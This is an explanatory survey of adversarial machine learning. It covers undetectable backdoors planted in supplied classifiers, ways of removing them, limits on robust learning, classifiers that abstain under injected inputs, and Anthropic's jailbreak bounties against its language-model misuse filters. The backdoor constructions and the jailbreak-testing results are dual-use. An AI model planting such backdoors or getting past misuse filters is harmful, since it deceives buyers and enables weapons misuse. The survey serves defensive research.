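Adversarial training is a defence for organizations that train their own classifiers. Many organizations instead pay another company to train them, because training takes expertise and expensive hardware. Even with plenty of data, a buyer may be unable to tell a sound classifier from a sabotaged one, because the necessary test would take too much computing time.

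In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) consider a bank that buys a loan classifier. The bank can measure the classifier's error on applications that were not used in training. But the supplier may have planted a backdoor that turns any rejection into an approval after a tiny change to the application, such as different final digits in the requested amount. The supplier could sell this service to applicants. The bank's measurements would not reveal the backdoor, because applications with these changes almost never occur by chance. Outsiders can also plant backdoors by poisoning training data, but a supplier can hide a backdoor much better because it controls the whole training process.

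### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues define a backdoor as a pair of algorithms. The first trains a classifier and produces a secret key. The second uses the key to change any input slightly so that the classifier's label flips. The backdoor is undetectable if no polynomial-time test can distinguish this classifier from an honestly trained one noticeably better than by guessing.

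In black-box testing, the buyer submits inputs and sees only the labels. A supplier can give any classifier, however it was trained, a backdoor that withstands this testing. The backdoor uses digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can compute but anyone can check with a public key. The backdoored classifier treats one part of each input as a message and another part as a possible signature. If the signature is valid, the classifier flips its label. Otherwise, it behaves like the original.

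Without the secret key, no efficient algorithm can find an input on which the two classifiers differ. Even someone who has seen many altered applications cannot alter a new one without the key. The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist, which are enough to build signatures. However, a buyer who reads the classifier's code may notice that it checks signatures.

In white-box testing, the buyer also sees the weights and the training data. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues prove that a backdoor can still go undetected in classifiers trained with random Fourier features, a method that passes each input through a layer of randomly chosen cosine functions and trains a linear classifier on the results. The supplier runs the method correctly on the buyer's data and tampers only with the random numbers, giving them a hidden periodic pattern. Adding one secret vector to an input then reverses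 the sign of every cosine, which flips the label.

To detect the pattern, the buyer would have to solve a problem called continuous learning with errors (CLWE), which is as hard as finding unusually short vectors in arbitrary lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions). A second white-box backdoor, for simple neural networks with a random first layer, relies instead on the assumption that the planted clique problem is hard. That problem is to tell a random network of links from one in which somebody has secretly linked every pair within a small group.

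The Fourier backdoor is easier to steal than the signature backdoor because the same change activates it for every input. Anyone who compares one altered application with its original learns the key. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues leave open whether a natural training method can have a backdoor that is both hard to copy and invisible in the weights. They also leave open whether their white-box backdoors can survive further training of all the layers, which is how developers usually train neural networks.

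### Limits on certification

Suppose a training method always produces robust classifiers and a supplier has an undetectable backdoor for it. No small change to an input flips the honest classifier's label, while the backdoored classifier has such a change near every input. An efficient test that passed all robust classifiers and failed all others would therefore detect the backdoor, so no such test exists. For tests that only query the classifier, this holds for every training method. For tests that inspect the weights, it holds only for methods with a white-box backdoor, such as random Fourier features.

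A test may still be reliable if it can reject some robust classifiers. An exact certificate for an input proves that no backdoor can change the classifier's output within the certified distance of that input. But an efficient test cannot pass honest classifiers much more often than backdoored ones that look the same to it, so a test that rejects nearly every backdoored classifier must also reject nearly every honest one from the same training method.

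Three obvious remedies each have weaknesses. The buyer could train the classifier further on its own data, but a supplier can rewrite any neural network, with one extra layer, so that gradient descent leaves it unchanged, though the buyer might notice that training has no effect. The buyer could apply randomized smoothing, which works if the noise is much larger than the supplier's changes to inputs, but a supplier who knows the noise level can design a backdoor that uses larger changes. The buyer could also demand a cryptographic proof that the supplier ran an agreed algorithm. The proof would have to cover the random numbers used in training, and producing it takes far more computation than the training itself. It also does not help a buyer who relies on the supplier to choose the algorithm.

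### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) presents methods that remove backdoors without detecting them, much as washing one's hands removes unseen germs. The methods only query the supplied classifier, and they assume nothing about how the supplier built it except that it is accurate on average, which the buyer can check. They also assume that the true labels follow a simple rule and that the supplier cannot influence this rule or the distribution of inputs.

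The simplest case is a model that predicts a number, such as a credit score, when the true score is close to a linear function of the features. The supplier may have corrupted the prediction for one applicant and everyone similar, so the buyer queries the model at two other points on a straight line through the applicant's point and extrapolates. If the scores are 29 at a distance of 9 from the applicant and 31 at a distance of 10, the score rises by 2 per unit, so the applicant's score is 11.

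The buyer chooses the two points so that each, taken alone, is a uniformly random input. The model is right on most random inputs, so both answers are probably right. If the buyer repeats this with new points and takes the median, a wrong result is very unlikely. The number of queries does not depend on the number of features n, and the buyer needs no labelled data. By contrast, learning a linear rule from scratch takes at least on the order of n examples.

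Extrapolation magnifies small errors. If both scores in the example may be off by 0.1, the result may be off by 1.9. Guaranteeing a score to within δ requires the supplied model to be accurate to within δ/(20n) on most inputs, where n is the number of features. With 100 features, a final score accurate to within one point requires a supplied model accurate to within 0.0005 points. The supplier can still shift the result by up to δ, so a backdoor could still help an applicant just below the cut-off. A refined method reduces the magnification and removes any systematic bias, but it needs some labelled data and assumes that the noise in the true labels is harmless.

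A second method produces a whole clean classifier for inputs made of yes-or-no features. It applies when the true rule is a weighted sum of parities, none with a very small weight. Each parity records whether an even or odd number of certain features are present. The buyer queries the supplied classifier to find which parities are in the sum, then estimates their weights from its own data. Every sufficiently accurate classifier leads to the same list of parities, so the supplier cannot influence the result.

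For decision trees that ask at most seven questions about 128 features, "sufficiently accurate" means an error rate of at most about one in 590,000. The method also requires all combinations of features to be equally likely, which is far from true of loan applications. Under these conditions, it runs in polynomial time for trees whose depth grows like the logarithm of the number of features. Theorists conjecture that no polynomial-time algorithm can learn such trees from random examples alone.

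Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable. A buyer with enough labelled data can always train a new classifier, so removal is useful only if it takes fewer resources than training a new one. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues use a 2009 theorem of Vitaly Feldman to show that removal cannot take substantially fewer resources if the method must work for every distribution of inputs. Under their guarantee, the cleaned classifier may still make mistakes, but the supplier cannot choose which inputs it gets wrong.

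### Tasks on which robust learning takes too long

A buyer that trains its own classifier avoids the supplier's backdoors, but training a robust one may require too much computation. *Adversarial examples from computational constraints* (Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn, 2018) lists four possible reasons why known classifiers are vulnerable to small changes to their inputs: no robust classifier exists, finding one takes too much data, finding one takes too much computation, or researchers have not yet found the right algorithm.

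If a robust classifier exists for every distribution in some family, the number of examples that robust empirical risk minimization needs grows only with the logarithm of the family's size, as in ordinary learning of a finite class of classifiers. This is evidence against a shortage of data as the obstacle to learning a robust classifier. But for a family of 2^1000 distributions, the method may have to compare 2^1000 classifiers.

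Bubeck and colleagues' main theorem shows that computation can be the obstacle to learning a robust classifier. It concerns statistical-query learners, which request averages over the distribution, such as how often a feature occurs together with a label, instead of looking at individual examples. Most standard training methods, including gradient descent, can work this way. They construct a task that a simple linear rule solves, but not robustly. A robust classifier exists, and a modest number of examples is enough to determine it, but any statistical-query learner needs exponentially many queries to find one, even if the answers are exponentially precise.

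The task hides the robust signal in a few random directions of a high-dimensional space. In all other directions the two classes look identical, and even in the hidden ones they have many of the same averages a learner might request. The theorem does not cover every algorithm, but Bubeck and colleagues believe the task is hard in general. They note that the only known problems where other algorithms beat such a bound involve systems of linear equations over finite fields.

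Together with Yin Tat Lee, they later found a task that is hard for all efficient learners if factoring large numbers is hard. *Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results* (Degwekar, Nakkiran and Vaikuntanathan, 2019) explains how it works. Each input is a label bit followed by a long string. In one class the string is random, and in the other it comes from a pseudorandom generator, which stretches a short random seed into a string that no efficient test can tell from a random one. Without an attacker, a classifier can read the first bit and always be right. If an attacker can change that bit, a robust classifier has to recognize the generator's strings. A secret piece of information makes this easy, so a fast robust classifier exists, but no efficient learner can find that classifier.

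That classifier withstands only a fixed number of changed bits. Degwekar and colleagues added an error-correcting code to obtain tasks in which the robust classifier withstands changes to an eighth of the bits, assuming only that one-way functions exist. They also built tasks that have a robust classifier but no efficient one.

All these tasks are artificial. Degwekar and colleagues proved a partial converse: if an efficient robust classifier exists for a task but is hard to learn, the task can be used to build a one-way function. They would find it very surprising if ordinary image recognition could be used to build cryptography this way, so they suggest that efficient robust learners for natural tasks probably exist but have not been found yet. This is a plausibility argument, and the converse holds only under a strict definition of "hard to learn", in which a single efficient attacker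 defeats every efficient learner.

Computationally hard problems can also help the defender. *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* (2019) describes classifiers for which harmful altered inputs exist, but no efficient attacker can find them. The construction uses digital signatures, as the black-box backdoor does.

### An efficient learner for normally distributed inputs

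*Geometrically Constrained Learning I* (Lange, Marcussen and Vasilyan, November 2026) gave an algorithm that learns robust classifiers under one strong assumption, that the inputs follow a standard normal distribution. In the paper, a classifier has boundary profile K if, for every distance r, the share of inputs within r of its boundary is at most Kr. A linear classifier whose boundary passes through the centre of the distribution has a K of about 0.8, so about 8% of inputs lie within 0.1 of its boundary.

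The algorithm competes with the most accurate classifier of profile K in the agnostic setting. Its output has an error at most ε higher, and the share of inputs within r of its boundary is at most a constant times Kr. With n features, the running time is n raised to a power of about

K²/ε² + K⁴r²/ε⁴

ignoring logarithmic factors. For fixed K and ε this is polynomial in n, but it is still impractical. With K = 1 and ε = r = 0.1, the power is on the order of 100, so 100 features would take something like 10^200 steps. When Kr is no larger than about ε, a faster statistical-query learner is essentially impossible, because the known lower bound for this problem has nearly the same exponent even without robustness.

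Earlier algorithms achieved similar accuracy by fitting a polynomial and labelling each input by the polynomial's sign. The sign can change many times over short distances, so a small change to an input may change its label. Checking for this directly would require finding the polynomial's highest and lowest values near the input, which is intractable in general. Lange and colleagues instead fit a polynomial Q(x, a) with an extra variable a, an idea they credit to OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol.

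In its ideal form, the method requires Q(x, a) to rise at least as fast in a as it can change in any direction of x. All values of Q(·, 0) within a distance r of x then lie between Q(x, −r) and Q(x, r). The algorithm keeps the average gap between these bounds small and labels each input by whether Q(x, 0) exceeds a threshold. A change to x of at most r can flip the label only if the threshold falls inside the gap, which is rare for a threshold chosen at random between 0 and 1.

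A buyer could have the supplied classifier label fresh, normally distributed inputs, then use this algorithm to train a replacement on those labels. Whether or not the original had a backdoor, a small change to an input can flip the replacement's label on only a small share of inputs. The replacement is accurate only if the original was close to some classifier with a small boundary profile, and it may still mislabel some inputs that carry the supplier's trigger.

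The result extends to a wider family of distributions only if an unproved statement about polynomials holds. Without any assumption on the inputs, learning all classifiers of this kind can take exponentially many examples. Lange and colleagues also describe testable sanitization, a method from other work in 2026. It needs no assumption on the inputs because the buyer starts with a classifier that the supplier claims is robust. The method either rejects the classifier or repairs it, but the repaired version withstands changes smaller by a factor of about √n, or 100 for inputs with 10,000 features. No method can reduce this loss by more than logarithmic factors.

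### The standing of the hardness assumptions

Two discoveries in late 2026 overturned beliefs about which problems are hard, but neither refutes an assumption behind these results:

| Assumption | What depends on it | Effect of the 2026 discoveries |
|---|---|---|
| One-way functions exist | Black-box backdoor; robust-learning tasks with an error-correcting code | None known |
| Short vectors in arbitrary lattices are hard to find | Backdoor in random Fourier features | None known; the new attack applies to structured lattices |
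| Planted cliques are hard to detect | Backdoor in simple networks with a random first layer | None known |
| Large numbers are hard to factor | First robust-learning task based on a pseudorandom generator | None known, but a large quantum computer could factor them |
| No assumption | Theorem on statistical-query learners | None possible |

In October, an AI system at OpenAI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that the logic problem 3-SAT takes exponential time in the worst case. The assumptions in the table are instead that certain problems have no polynomial-time algorithm, and an algorithm can be faster than exponential but still far slower than polynomial. All of these assumptions would fail if P equalled NP, but that question remains open.

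The refutation may not speed up the search for a backdoor key. A buyer can express the search as a 3-SAT problem, but this takes roughly one variable for each logic gate in the program that checks a key. Suppose a key has 256 bits, checking it takes 100,000 gates, and solving 3-SAT with s variables takes 2^√s steps. The search would then take about 2^316 steps, more than the 2^256 needed to try every key. For planted cliques, exhaustive search over small groups was already much faster than exponential, so the planted-clique assumption never depended on exponential hardness.

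The November discovery is a quantum algorithm for lattice problems, one of the results from an unreleased Claude model that Anthropic published in four papers. Root.cz's *Claude objavil teoretický kvantový útok na mriežkové problémy* identifies the problems as variants of Ring-LWE and Module-LWE, which use structured lattices because their extra algebraic regularity makes encryption more efficient. The Fourier backdoor relies on arbitrary lattices, which need not have that structure. According to The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026), Anthropic said that its results lowered its long-term confidence in structured lattices and raised its confidence in unstructured ones. The news therefore slightly strengthens the case that buyers cannot detect the Fourier backdoor.

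A supplier could also build the signature backdoor from structured lattices, and a new theoretical attack on these lattices would not threaten it in practice. Researchers who reviewed the attack told NPR that it would need at least 2^1000 quantum bits, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe (*Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption*, 2026). If the attack became practical, the supplier could switch to signatures based on another one-way function.

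The hardness of factoring is the least secure of these assumptions, because a large enough quantum computer could factor efficiently. Infosecurity Magazine's *Experts Urge Firms to Continue PQC Transition Amid Anthropic Rumors* reports on a 23 November paper that makes such an attack on a common key size more efficient. If factoring became easy, the first task based on a pseudorandom generator would lose its proof of hardness, but the tasks that Degwekar and colleagues built from one-way functions would remain hard as long as other functions remained one-way.

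## Classifiers that may decline to answer

Robust learning protects only against changes that somebody has listed in advance or that stay within a set distance. A fraudster can submit a payment that resembles nothing in the training data, and a classifier that must label every input can only guess. A classifier that may abstain can refuse such an input and pass it to a person or a default rule. Theorists have proved guarantees for classifiers of this kind against attackers who may submit any input, though most of these theorems include no penalty for refusing the attacker's own inputs.

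### Errors on Q and refusals on P

In *Beyond Perturbations*, Goldwasser and colleagues let P be the distribution of ordinary data and Q the distribution of inputs the classifier receives in use. Q can be any distribution. The same true rule, a member of the concept class, determines the correct labels for inputs from both. The learner receives n labelled examples from P and n unlabelled inputs from Q, and it outputs a classifier and a set of inputs on which that classifier will answer.

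The learner has to answer few inputs from Q wrongly and refuse few inputs from P. It cannot guarantee that it will refuse few inputs from Q, because it may have to refuse nearly all of them if Q has nothing in common with P. But if Q is P with 10% of its inputs replaced by an attacker, a learner that refuses 1% of P refuses at most 11% of Q.

Refusing to answer is not enough if the learner must decide what to refuse before it sees any test inputs. An attacker who finds one misclassified input can submit it repeatedly, and because each copy looks ordinary, only the cluster of copies is suspicious. A payment screen can look for clusters if it handles payments in batches or reviews the day's decisions afterwards.

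Suppose a bank's only feature is the amount of a payment, fraud occupies one unknown interval of amounts, and all 10,000 training payments are legitimate. The fraudulent interval must then lie in a gap between neighbouring training amounts, but the bank does not know which. Refusing payments in every gap would mean refusing almost all new payments, so the bank waits for 10,000 new payments and refuses only those in gaps that contain more than 100 of them. It approves at most 100 fraudulent payments, or 1% of the batch, because all the fraud is in one gap. Fewer than 100 gaps can contain more than 100 payments each, and an average gap holds 0.01% of legitimate payments, so the bank refuses about 1% of legitimate payments. An attacker who knows the training data can put more than 100 payments in each of the widest gaps, which raises the share of legitimate payments refused to about 5.6%.

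### The Rejectron algorithm

Goldwasser and colleagues' algorithm, Rejectron, extends this idea to any class of finite VC dimension. It first trains a classifier h by ERM on the labelled examples. It then looks for another classifier in the class that agrees with h on every training example but disagrees with h on more than a share ε of the test inputs, counting only those not yet refused. If it finds one, it refuses every input on which the two disagree and searches again, until no such classifier remains.

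The limit on errors follows from the stopping rule. The true classifier agrees with h on all the training examples. If h were wrong on more than a fraction ε of the test inputs it still answers, the search could have found the true classifier, so the algorithm would not have stopped.

Each round removes more than a share ε of the test inputs, so there are at most 1/ε rounds, and few classifiers define the region where the algorithm answers. That region contains all n training examples, because the algorithm never refuses one. The algorithm is therefore unlikely to refuse much of P.

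With the best choice of ε, both the share of wrong answers among the test inputs and the share of ordinary inputs refused are, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most

√(2d·log₂(2n)/n) + log₂(1/δ)/n

The bound holds even if the attacker sees the training data and h before replacing any number of the test inputs. Correctly labeled training examples added by the attacker do not weaken it.

For the bank's intervals, d is 2, and the formula gives a limit of 7.6% with 95% confidence. For a malware screen that uses a linear classifier on 100 features, the limit is 6.5% with a million labelled files and a million new ones. Reaching 1% takes about 54 million of each. The designer can also accept more refusals to reduce errors, but with a million files, a 1% limit on errors raises the guaranteed limit on refusals to 42%. No algorithm can do much better in general, because some classes require on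 the order of d/ε² labelled examples and as many test inputs.

The bound limits errors as a share of all test inputs, so it offers little protection against rare attacks. In the malware example, a 6.5% bound allows 65,000 errors in a million files, so an attacker who submits 1,000 malicious files could get every one accepted without violating the guarantee. The theorem is useful against bulk attacks such as spam, but much less useful against a single network intrusion among 100,000 events.

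Rejectron's guarantee also requires the class to contain a perfect classifier. If the best available classifier errs on 2% of each distribution, no learner can guarantee that errors on Q and refusals on P are both below 5%. Computing time is another obstacle, because Rejectron relies on ERM. *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) avoids hardness results for linear classifiers in this model, but its learner must be able to obtain labels for inputs it chooses.

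Goldwasser and colleagues tested a simplified version on images of eight handwritten letters. Their simulated attacker found one misclassified image of each letter and submitted 3,000 copies of it, each with one pixel slightly changed. SelectiveNet, an existing method that decides what to refuse without seeing test inputs, failed on these copies. The simplified method trains a second classifier to tell training inputs from test inputs and refuses inputs that clearly belong to the test set. It kept both errors and refusals low, though thousands of near-identical images are easy for it to detect.

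### Injected inputs in a stream

Many systems must decide on each input as it arrives. *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (Goel, Hanneke and colleagues, 2023) studies a stream of T inputs in which an adversary may replace any number of ordinary inputs with ones it chooses. The learner answers or refuses and then sees the correct label, but it never finds out which inputs the adversary replaced. Every wrong answer counts as a mistake, but a refusal counts only if the input was ordinary.

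When a learner must classify every input using a threshold on a suspicion score, an adversary can force it to make endless mistakes. A learner that refuses every score between the highest one labelled "normal" and the lowest one labelled "attack" makes no mistakes. An ordinary score falls in that gap only if it is one of the two ordinary scores so far that are closest to the true threshold, one on each side. The chance of this is at most 2/n for the n-th ordinary score, so the expected number of refusals over a million ordinary inputs is at most about 29. Scores injected by the adversary can only narrow the gap, because their labels are correct.

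Refusing whenever the label is uncertain does not work for most classes. If attacks are the inputs whose scores fall in some unknown interval, and no attack has appeared yet, almost any new score might belong to that interval, so the learner would refuse nearly everything. To avoid this, it has to label some inputs it is uncertain about and learn from its mistakes.

If the learner knows the distribution of ordinary inputs, it can measure how much information it would gain from each mistake. *Tight Mistake-Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections* (Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) improves on Goel and colleagues' method by combining several measures of uncertainty into one score. For each k up to d, the learner calculates the probability that k random ordinary inputs could still receive every combination of labels, multiplies it by β^k, and adds up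 the results. β sets the balance between mistakes and refusals.

When an input arrives, the learner computes what the score would become under each label. If both values exceed three quarters of the current score, it refuses to answer. Otherwise, it chooses the label with the higher value, so a mistake cuts the score by at least a quarter. The score starts at no more than (1 + β)^d and never falls below 1, which limits the number of mistakes. The learner refuses to label an ordinary input with probability at most 2/β.

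The learner usually doesn't know the distribution of ordinary inputs. Edelman and Goel (2026) proved in *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections* that without this knowledge, a learner facing T inputs can be forced to a combined total of mistakes and refusals of ordinary inputs on the order of √T, even for a class of VC dimension 1. For a million inputs, their construction uses about 1,000 blocks of 1,000 inputs. Each block has its own set of about 1,000 possible inputs, one of which is an attack, and the learner doesn't know which. Only one block, chosen at random, contains ordinary inputs, but all the blocks look alike. An answer on an unfamiliar input has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong, and a refusal has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of falling in the ordinary block. Whether the learner answers or refuses, the expected total is on the order of 1,000. A learner that knew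 the ordinary distribution could refuse everything in the other blocks without penalty.

Yu and Blanchard (2026), in *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions*, gave the first learner that works for every class of finite VC dimension without this knowledge. They also showed that any learner must sometimes either make on the order of T^α mistakes or refuse on the order of T^(1−α) ordinary inputs, for any α between 0 and 1. Blanchard and colleagues then found the best possible trade-off against an adversary that fixes its injections in advance. The last column of the table applies the bounds to a class with d = 101 and a million inputs, ignoring unspecified constants and, in the third row, logarithmic factors:

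| Result | Mistakes | Ordinary inputs refused | For d = 101, T = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known distribution, Goel and colleagues | d² log T | 6d | 141,000 and 606 |
| Known distribution, Blanchard and colleagues | d log(1 + T)/log(4/3) | 2 | 4,850 and 2 |
| Unknown distribution, Yu and Blanchard | T^(3/4) | d²T^(3/4) | 32,000 and no useful limit |
| Unknown distribution, Blanchard and colleagues | √(dT) | √(dT) | 10,000 and 10,000 |

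The known-distribution results also hold against an adversary that adapts to the learner. Adaptive adversaries are harder to handle when the distribution is unknown. For linear classifiers on p features, Blanchard and colleagues' bound then includes a term of order p⁵·log⁵ T, where T is the number of inputs. With a million inputs, this term exceeds a million even for two features. Edelman and Goel's learner for two features has a total of order T^(2/3), or 10,000 for a million inputs, ignoring logarithmic factors.

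By contrast, Blum and colleagues found that unlimited poisoned training examples, all correctly labelled, can defeat any learner of linear rules with two features. In a stream of a million inputs, such an attack on one chosen input causes one mistake, and the learner can decline to answer the injected examples or answer them correctly.

### Answers that state how much poisoning they withstand

The learners described so far assume correct labels. *Robustly-reliable learners under poisoning attacks* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2022) allows an attacker to replace training examples and change their labels. Its learners give each answer along with the share of corrupted examples it can withstand. Up to that share, the answer is guaranteed to be correct if the true classifier is in the class the learner considers, whereas certificates from voting over blocks of data guarantee only that poisoning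 did not change the answer.

Suppose a bank has 10,000 training examples and receives a loan application. The best classifier that would approve it disagrees with 20 of the examples, and the best that would reject it disagrees with 301. The learner outputs "approve" with a guarantee that holds for up to 300 corrupted examples, or 3%. If the attacker changed no more than 300, the true classifier disagrees with at most 300, so it cannot be one that would reject the application.

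An answer whose level is too low amounts to a refusal. For linear classifiers on nine features, with inputs spread evenly over a ball and 1% of a large training set poisoned, the learner is confident on over 80% of inputs. With 100 features, the same formula guarantees confidence on only 34% of inputs. No learner with this kind of guarantee can do better on a given sample, because the attacker can relabel examples to make two classifiers equally plausible, as under nasty noise.

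An attacker within the budget therefore cannot cause a confident error but can still force low-confidence answers on chosen inputs. Balcan and colleagues suggest estimating the size of the confident region before deployment to see whether the system would refuse too often.

### Provoked refusals and their cost

A refusal often does much less harm than a mistake. *Theoretically Grounded Loss Functions and Algorithms for Score-Based Multi-Class Abstention* (2023) gives the example of a bank's automated phone system, where a wrong answer may cancel a customer's card and a refusal only transfers the call to a human operator. But operators cost money, and an attacker can use up their time by forcing refusals.

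Suppose a bank screens 100,000 legitimate payments a day and refuses 1% of them. At $4 per review, the 1,000 reviews cost $4,000. An attacker then submits 25,000 strange payments, and the screen correctly refuses them all. The bank now needs 26,000 reviews, costing $104,000. If its staff can handle 2,000 a day, they get through less than 8% of the queue, and honest customers wait in the same queue as the attacker's payments. In the theorems on P and Q and on injected inputs, only the 1,000 refusals of legitimate payments count, so the total is the same on both days. In the taxonomy of Barreno and colleagues, flooding the queue this way is an availability attack.

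Theorists leave out these refusals because otherwise the total would grow with the number of injected inputs, which is unlimited in the sequential model. *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples* (Kalai and Kanade, 2021) does assign a fixed loss to every refusal, and its bound on the average loss includes an extra term equal to that fixed loss times the share of adversarial inputs. In the bank's case, that share is 20%, so the term is $0.80 per payment, or $100,000 a day. The defender can lower it only by reducing the loss per refusal or by limiting how many inputs an attacker can submit.

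In some applications, it is realistic to assume that refusals carry no penalty. Blanchard and colleagues give the example of a processor that guesses which way a program will branch and starts work early. If it declines to guess, it waits for the answer, as a simpler processor always would. An attacker who provokes refusals on injected inputs can therefore only slow it to the simpler processor's speed.

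The theorems count refusals that an attacker provokes on other people's ordinary inputs, but only in total. Goel and colleagues call an ordinary input attackable if some set of injected examples would make the learner refuse it. For classes of VC dimension 1, their learner ensures that when T is a million, at most about 270 inputs in any set of ordinary inputs are attackable. But the few victims may not be random. In the bank's interval example, an attacker can send 101 payments close to one merchant's price. The bank then refuses every payment in that gap, and the merchant may lose all its sales while the overall refusal rate barely changes.

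Goldwasser and colleagues warn that, even without an attacker, a classifier may decline to answer more often for people from groups that are rare in its training data. They also warn that the option to decline may give designers an excuse not to collect better data.

The theorems here don't cover what happens after a classifier refuses to answer. Reviewers make mistakes, and an attacker who can provoke refusals can predict the result of a default rule. If the default is to approve, the attacker's payment goes through. If it is to block, the attacker can stop other people's payments.

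## Misuse filters on large language models

AI companies use classifiers, usually called filters, to stop language models from helping with weapons and cyberattacks. A filter may classify what the user types, what the model writes, or both. When it blocks a request, the user gets either a refusal or an answer from a weaker model. Nobody can write down a perturbation map that contains every wording of a forbidden request, so the guarantees for robust learning don't apply, and companies rely on tests instead. Anthropic has published detailed results for its own filters.

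### Training a filter from written rules

A jailbreak is a way of wording requests so that a model gives help its developer meant it to withhold. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) focus on universal jailbreaks, which work for the great majority of questions in a field. They reason that a novice trying to make a weapon needs correct, detailed answers at many steps and cannot check them. Stopping universal jailbreaks is easier than achieving low robust error, because robust error is measured against an attacker who can alter each input differently.

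Training starts from a "constitution", a list in plain English of permitted and restricted kinds of content. For example, the list for chemical weapons permits explanations of high-school chemistry and restricts help with acquiring controlled chemicals. A language model without safety training writes questions in each category, along with harmful and harmless answers. The developers add translations, paraphrases and simulated jailbreaks, as well as harmless text from contractors to reduce false alarms. They train language models to classify these examples. To cover a new threat, they revise the list and generate new data.

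One filter checks the user's prompt, and another checks the answer as the model writes it. After each token, the second filter estimates how likely the complete answer is to be harmful and cuts it off if the estimate passes a threshold. Most of the filters' training data is synthetic and differs from real traffic, so PAC guarantees, which assume that both come from the same distribution, would not hold even without an attacker.

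### A bounty for universal jailbreaks

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype, and about 183 actively took part. They tried to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and could earn up to $15,000 per report. An automatic grader accepted an answer if its score for relevant detail was at least half that of an unguarded model's answers. The testers knew how the system was designed, and for most of the programme they could resubmit once after learning which answers had passed. A real attacker would usually get less feedback.

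Sharma and colleagues estimate that the testers spent 4,720 hours (90% confidence interval: 3,242 to 7,417). None of the 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions, though nine contained answers to more than six. When an answer had to match the unguarded model's level of detail to count, no report contained more than five. One apparent success came from an error in the software around the filters.

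Sharma and colleagues estimate the effect on a real weapons project by treating it as a series of independent steps, each with an assumed 60% chance of a detailed answer. If only detailed answers are useful, an attacker gets through 20 steps with probability 0.6^20, or about one in 27,000. They acknowledge that the calculation is only illustrative. An attacker who can retry a failed step or find the missing information elsewhere has a better chance.

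The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, far too much for a commercial product. Sharma and colleagues therefore built a cheaper version with smaller classifiers and a longer list of permitted content. This version covered only chemical weapons. In automated tests on 5,681 jailbreak attempts that used methods absent from the training data, the guarded model blocked 95%, compared with 14% for the same model without filters. The filters raised the refusal rate on 5,000 real conversations by 0.38 percentage points and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

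These figures come from a fixed set of attempts that could not adapt to the filter, so they do not show that the improved version would have withstood the bounty programme. If 5% of attempts succeed, an attacker who picks from the set at random needs about 20 tries on average. The refusal rate also depends on which topics the filter covers. With the prototype's broader list of weapons topics, a system built with the improved method refused about 1.74% of ordinary traffic.

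### Cheaper filters that read the model's internals

A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) described a successor with three main changes. The first is an "exchange classifier", which reads the answer together with the prompt because some answers can be recognized as harmful only in context. It uses about 50% more compute than the previous pair of filters.

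The second change reduces the computation required. A lightweight classifier screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a more compute-intensive classifier, which decides whether to block them. The first stage can raise many false alarms without annoying users, because each alarm only triggers a second check. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI also uses two stages, starting with a fast classifier that recognizes sensitive topics.

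The third change replaces the lightweight classifier with a linear probe. As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces numbers called activations. The probe is a linear classifier that uses these activations as its features. The model has already computed them, so the probe adds almost no computation. For an open Google model with 27 billion parameters, Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe takes about 377,000 operations per token. A separate filter with four billion parameters would take about eight billion, or 21,000 times as many.

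The probe is harder to train than its simple design suggests, because each training label applies to a whole exchange but the probe has to score every token, and a harmful exchange may begin with harmless words. Ordinary training would raise the probe's scores for those words wherever they occur. The researchers therefore average the scores over 16 tokens and give the most weight in training to the places where the scores for harm are highest. The probe can then give a harmless opening a low score, while training still heavily penalizes high scores on harmless exchanges.

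If the probe's score passes a threshold, a separate classifier reads the exchange, and the final score combines both scores, with 55% of the weight on the probe's. The combination works better than either part alone. The probe's scores correlate less with the separate classifier's than a second separate classifier's would, so it is harder for an attacker to fool both at once. Voting among classifiers helps in robust learning for a similar reason. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), a study of filters for Google's model, cites other experiments in which probes acted as a first filter before a classifier that needs more compute.

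Cunningham and colleagues again paid people to find universal jailbreaks, this time with eight questions. They counted a finding as high-risk if one attack answered more than five questions with at least half of an unguarded model's score:

| System | Computing cost relative to previous generation | High-risk findings | Attempts | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
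| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two separate classifiers in stages | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then separate classifier | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system, and none found a jailbreak that got it to answer all eight questions with half the detail an unguarded model gives. Expert testers outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the version with two separate classifiers, though this took substantial effort.

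The evidence is stronger for lower cost than for greater robustness. At the previous generation's rate of 13 findings in 695,000 attempts, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 findings on average. If attempts were independent, chance alone would produce one or none about 12% of the time, but they were not independent. The systems also guarded different models, and the questions and payments changed between tests.

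Testers found no universal jailbreak in 1,736 hours, but this is also limited statistical evidence of security. If testers find such jailbreaks at a constant average rate, the result is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a rate of up to about one per 580 hours. A well-funded group could spend that much time, although it might lose its accounts while trying.

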